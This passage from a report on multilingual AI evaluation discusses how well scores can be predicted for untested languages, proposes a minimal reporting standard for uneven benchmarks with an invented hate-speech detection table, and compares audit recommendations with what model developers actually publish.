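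*DEPART* is the closest of these studies to the multilingual case. Many of its combinations of language and benchmark had only one result per model, and its hierarchical statistical model pulled these sparse results towards their group's average. Languages typically differed by 8 or 9 points after the researchers adjusted for the model and the benchmark. Script, language family, resource level and distance from English explained 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge and understanding tests and 92% on reasoning tests.

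Those figures suggest that a tester could predict much of a language's score before running any test. The researchers checked this with a separate model, which predicted accuracy in languages it had not seen to within about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. The 7-point error is not much smaller than the typical difference between languages. Individual models also scored about 5 points higher or lower in particular languages for reasons that no measured feature explained. The researchers think these differences come from the training data, which developers don't disclose.

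Borrowing results from another benchmark is even riskier. On reasoning tests, a model's score on one benchmark typically differed by about 12 points from what its overall level would suggest. The analysis also failed for translation and summarisation because the 12 available languages were too few and too closely related to separate the effects of script and language family.

### Predicting scores for untested languages

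Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested such predictions directly in *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*. They tried to predict how well mBERT and XLM-R, fine-tuned on English data for 11 tasks, would score in other languages. Their predictors used features such as the amount of pretraining text in a language, the language's similarity to English, and how finely the model splits its words. For each task, they held out one language at a time and compared the predicted score with the real one.

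| Method, for XLM-R | Average error over 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Average score of the other languages on the same task | 6.9 points |
| Best predictor trained on one task | 5.5 points |
| Best predictor trained on several tasks | 5.0 points |

The best predictor was less than 2 points better than a plain average. Its error was about 10 points on linking names in text to encyclopedia entries and 9 on finding names in text. With an average error of 5 points, the predictions can help a developer spot languages where a model will probably do badly, but they are too imprecise to rank two similar models.

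In a harder test, the predictors were trained only on well-resourced languages and applied to the others. For XLM-R, two of the predictors that used a single task did worse than the plain average. Those that used several tasks did better, but they were given the held-out languages' real scores on the other tasks. A language with only one dataset has no such scores, and at least a fifth of the languages in the 51-benchmark audit have only one.

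XLM-R and mBERT are now old, and neither Ahuja and colleagues nor the *DEPART* study predicted scores for individual classes. If overall accuracy in an unseen language is uncertain by 4 to 7 points, recall on a rare class is probably harder to predict, since it also depends on how people express that category there. A prediction can help a team decide which language to test next, but it shouldn't appear in a results table unless it is labeled as a prediction, and it can't support a claim that a model is safe in a language.

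### A minimal report

A reader needs five things to interpret scores on an uneven benchmark:

1. the number of test items for every class in every language;
2. the set of labels that models could choose from in each language;
3. the exact formula of each metric, including the rule for a class that is absent;
4. the score and its interval for each cell, with any estimate from other languages marked as such;
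5. the languages and cells left out of each average.

If the invented benchmark had another language, L, with no hateful posts, the main table could look like this. The model again flags about 10% of the neutral posts in every language.

| Language | Hateful posts | Recall (95% interval) | Neutral posts | False positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 80% (75% to 84%) | 700 | 10% (8% to 12%) |
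| B | 30 | 80% (63% to 90%) | 970 | 10% (8% to 12%) |
| K | 5 | 2 of 5 (12% to 77%) | 995 | 10% (8% to 12%) |
| L | 0 | not measured | 1,000 | 10% (8% to 12%) |

Even in L, the test measures how often the model raises false alarms, and leaving the row blank would hide that rate. Average recall is 80% over A and B but 67% if K is included with equal weight, which is why the list includes the fifth item.

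With many classes and languages, such a table is too long for the body of a paper. Researchers can publish the confusion matrix for each language in a file instead. Readers could then calculate any score they prefer, using their own rule for absent classes.

### What the audits recommend and what developers publish

The two 2026 audits also recommend better reporting, but mainly about where the data came from. Onuoha and colleagues want dataset creators to publish a table with the size, origin and format of each language's data. They also ask for annotator agreement in each language, or a sentence explaining why it is missing, for instance because the team wanted to limit annotators' exposure to abuse. They say model developers should not cite a collection's total number of languages as evidence of safety in any one of them, and they suggest that conferences consider requiring the table for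 papers that claim multilingual coverage.

In an audit of 51 benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard evaluation card for model releases. The card would list the datasets used for each language and take account of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test items in training. They also ask developers to state which claims their results do and do not support.

| Item | Onuoha and colleagues | The 51-benchmark audit |
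|---|---|---|
| Number of items | per language, not per class | not specified |
| Label set per language | no | no |
| Metric formula and rule for absent classes | no | no |
| Interval for each score | no | no |
| Limits on what the results support | yes | yes |
| Origin of the texts | yes | yes |
| Annotator agreement per language | yes | no |
| Check for test items in training data | no | yes |

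A benchmark could follow both sets of recommendations and still not state that its Zulu slice has few hateful tweets. The minimal report would not show that a cell consists of poor translations or that a model had already seen the items, so the two kinds of information should be reported together.

Published results usually contain much less. According to *DEPART*, most multilingual evaluations give the accuracy in each language and a plain average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no measure of uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI evaluation. In his review of SemEval papers, Opitz found that few researchers state which macro-F1 formula they used.

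Model releases often don't list the languages tested. Among the 23 releases in the 51-benchmark audit, 11 of the 15 open models named the languages in their multilingual tests, but only one of the eight closed models did. Three releases, all of open models, reported checking for contamination. The three multilingual datasets that developers cited most often, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four of the 23 reports, so readers can rarely compare two models on the same multilingual test, let alone on the same category in the same language.
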